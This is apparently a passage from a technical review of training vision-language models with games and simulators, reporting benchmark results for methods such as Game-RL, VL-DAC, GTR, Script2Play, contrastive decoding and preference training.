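| Card games | 37.6% | 40.9% | 46.4% | 45.0% |
| Racing games | 30.7% | 32.9% | 38.7% | 37.9% |

Training on a different genre gave between a quarter and two fifths of the gain from training on the tested genre, so most of the skill is specific to a genre. Genres differ in their screen layouts and objects as well as their artwork, so this isn't a direct test of art style. The benchmark includes pixel art, but Qi and colleagues don't score it separately.

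In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained three VLMs on 20 games to reason about objects rather than find them. They used language models to help write the code for the games and for programs that generate questions with known answers, such as where a Sokoban player will be after four moves. They then tested the VLMs on those games and ten others. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

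| Model | Method | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Copying worked solutions | +25.0 | +6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Reinforcement learning | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | Copying worked solutions | +24.2 | −0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | Reinforcement learning | +6.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Copying worked solutions | +23.2 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning | +6.4 | +3.5 |

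Copying produced much larger gains on the trained games, but most of those gains disappeared on new games. A larger share of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over, though that gain was small. The comparison is uneven because the copying runs used 40,000 examples and the reinforcement learning runs used 5,000. Reinforcement learning took about 22 hours on five A800 graphics processors.

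Playing a game is a different task from answering questions about it. On six interactive puzzles from another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored zero before and after reinforcement learning. In an easier version, its average completion rate rose from 12% to 24%. Most of the increase came from two puzzles, mazes (18% to 36%) and the Tower of Hanoi (26% to 62%), while Sokoban barely changed. In the mazes, the share of moves that brought the player closer to the exit rose only from 49% to 54%, but small improvements in single moves can add up over an episode.

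### Reinforcement learning in simulators

Training inside a simulator lets a model learn from the results of its own moves. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (Bredis, Dereka and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-DAC, a method in which the VLM writes some reasoning and then an action as text. A critic estimates once per game step how much better or worse things went than expected, and PPO applies this estimate to each token in the reply. An older method, RL4VLM, needs a hand-set weight to balance the reasoning against the action, and a badly chosen weight can ruin the training.

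Gemma 3 4B, which never finished FrozenLake alone, learned a simple 3D navigation task with VL-DAC and succeeded 93% of the time. With RL4VLM, it averaged 55% or 82%, depending on the weight setting. A 50,000-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 hours on one H100 processor.

The gains outside the training simulator were modest. After training in ALFWorld, Qwen2-VL-7B's progress on the BALROG games rose from 3.94% to 6.02%. Bredis and colleagues describe this as a 50% improvement, but it is only about two percentage points. In the earlier version of the paper, Bredis and colleagues (2025) also report a rise from 30.9% to 32.5% on a route-planning test, based on a single run. The BALROG games look very different from ALFWorld's household scenes, so some of what the model learned carried over. That could be better visual reading or just better habits of acting step by step.

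#### When the reasoning collapses

Rewarding only the outcome can make a model's reasoning worse. Wei and colleagues trained LLaVA on a card game in which the player must combine four pictured cards into a formula that equals 24. The model soon wrote the same reasoning for different cards, such as that it should add "10" to the formula. Training for twice as long or using a 13-billion-parameter model did not prevent this. The reward depended only on the action, so the training did not directly penalise false descriptions of the cards.

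GTR uses GPT-4o to check the model's reasoning at every step and rewrite it if necessary. The model learns to copy the corrected reasoning, while PPO trains its choice of actions.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LLaVA before reinforcement learning | 3.0% |
| Outcome rewards only | 2.5% |
| Copying corrected reasoning only | 11.0% |
| GTR | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o with tools, as used for the corrections | 13.5% |

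The trained model outperformed its corrector but needed it throughout training. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the corrector's influence, the collapse began to return. The corrector did not help without tools, such as code that finds valid formulas. Having the model copy GPT-4o's actions as well as its reasoning worked badly, partly because GPT-4o hallucinated.

The method therefore depends on the corrector's accuracy. In a game with unfamiliar sprites, a general VLM might misread the same objects as the model it is correcting. A corrector with access to the simulator's true state would avoid this.

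A Pac-Man agent trained from screenshots went wrong in a similar way. As training continued, its average probability of choosing the first "avoid the ghosts" route in twelve fixed situations rose from 15% to 80%. It cleared 57 of 2,304 games earlier in training and 1 of 2,964 later. Extra rewards for partial progress are not a safe solution either. In another run, they helped raise the agent's score on the training objective from 49 to 126, while its wins fell from 15 to 2 out of 96.

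### Automatically generated games

A simulator's internal state can also help in training, even when the model can't access it during play. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train Script2Play, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. A coding agent writes a small game, a program that checks for success, and an expert player that reads exact positions from the engine. The expert plays with a keyboard and mouse, and the model learns by behavioural cloning to produce the same inputs from the picture and an instruction.

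Automated checks reject games that the expert can't win, that random play can win, or that the player can win while ignoring the instruction. The generator also varies the scenery, characters and camera. The final training set contained only successful play, with 123.4 hours from 41 Roblox games and 26.9 hours from Minecraft.

Script2Play scored 0.640 out of 1 on five 3D games from *OmniGameArena*, compared with 0.473 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The games were built in an engine not used in this training. In Minecraft, Script2Play completed 69.6% of tasks, while the much larger Gemini 4 Argon completed 82.7% without this training. In the shooter Doom, Script2Play averaged 12.9, below the 14.5 of an earlier game-playing model. Doom is the closest of these tests to pixel art because its enemies are low-resolution sprites.

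Liu and colleagues froze the vision encoder and connector during training, so the rest of the model learned to use the encoder's existing output. That output evidently contained enough information for the new 3D games. A 7-billion-parameter version trained only on Minecraft scored just 0.028 on the five new games. It used an older base model and far less data, but the difference fits the idea that variety in training matters.

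The researchers then trained versions on different skills and tested them on three of the new games.

| Training | Shooting game | Obstacle course | Dodging game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Random play | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

A skill could carry over to new graphics, but a version without the right skill did about as badly as random play. More skills did not always help, since versions that had learned to run and jump tended to keep moving forward in the dodging game and fall.

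### Methods aimed at hallucination itself

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks its words and needs no training. At each token, the model processes the real image $x$ and a heavily distorted copy $x'$. It then scores each possible token $y$ by

$$(1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid x) - \alpha \log p(y \mid x')$$

Given the distorted copy, the model would write mainly from expectation. The formula reduces the influence of that expectation, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the reduction.

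In the earlier example of the missing key, the model's prior odds were 9 to 1 that a key was present, and a weak visual signal lowered them to 6 to 1. If the distorted copy leaves the odds at 9 to 1, contrastive decoding with $\alpha = 1$ gives $6^2/9$, or 4 to 1. The probability of reporting a key falls only from 86% to 80%. With $\alpha = 5$, it falls to 44%.

In effect, the method counts the visual evidence more than once. It does nothing if the encoder has lost the detail, because both images then give the same odds. If the model has misread a sprite, the method strengthens the error. It also roughly doubles the computation and needs access to token probabilities.

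Preference training changes the model's weights instead. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same image, one accurate ($y_w$) and one containing a hallucination ($y_l$). It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the accurate reply becomes more likely relative to the false one.

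Games are well suited to training on pairs of accurate and inaccurate replies, since the engine can supply any number of them, such as "the hole is on the right" and "the hole is below". But the training formula rewards only the difference between the two replies. If the accurate replies also tend to be shorter, the model may learn to avoid fabrications by leaving things out.

Researchers have tested both kinds of method mostly on photographs, where the setting is a good guide to which objects are present. Success on photographs is weak evidence that either kind would help with an ambiguous sprite or an object one cell out of place.

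### A better harness with the same model

A harness can prevent some bad moves even if the model doesn't improve. In the screenshot version of Pac-Man, Wang and colleagues' harness used the exact positions and states of the ghosts from the game engine to build and check routes for collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts or chasing vulnerable ones. The model chose one of these routes, and the harness carried out the moves.

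They tested two changes. The first improved the safety check so that it considered where ghosts could be over the next two moves and, for a nearby pellet, whether the player could escape after eating it. The second made the harness follow the chosen route to its end, unless the route became invalid or unsafe, instead of recalculating it after every move. The table shows games cleared out of 64, before and after the two-stage visual training.

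| Route | Safety check | Original model, no extra lives | Trained model, no extra lives | Original model, three extra lives | Trained model, three extra lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated | Basic | 2 | 7 | 17 | 40 |
| Recalculated | Improved | 11 | 18 | 37 | 59 |
| Fixed | Basic | 3 | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Fixed | Improved | 9 | 27 | 37 | 62 |

Together, the improved safety check and fixed routes raised the trained model's clears from 40 to 62 with three extra lives, and from 7 to 27 with none, without changing its weights. Most of the gain came from the safety check. Fixed routes helped less consistently. With the basic check, they barely changed the trained model's results but raised the original model's clears from 17 to 27 with three extra lives. With the improved check, they helped the trained model but not the original one.

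The visual training also helped under every version of the harness, even though the harness had the engine data. The model still used the screenshot to choose among routes, so better perception may explain the gain, but the second stage of training could also have improved its choices. Every game used the same maze and paused while the model decided.

Wang and colleagues later replaced the engine data with readings of the screenshots and feedback from the game, such as how far the player had moved and where it had eaten a pellet. In a new comparison, the agent with three extra lives cleared 60 of 64 games with engine data and 55 without it. With no extra lives, it cleared 26 with engine data and 19 without it. The version without engine data needed about 257 additional screen readings per game with no extra lives and 403 with three.

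An early prototype of that version had cleared none of 64 games under either condition. The later version had more precise feedback and safer memory rules, though other parts may also have changed. It still sometimes missed or misplaced ghosts.
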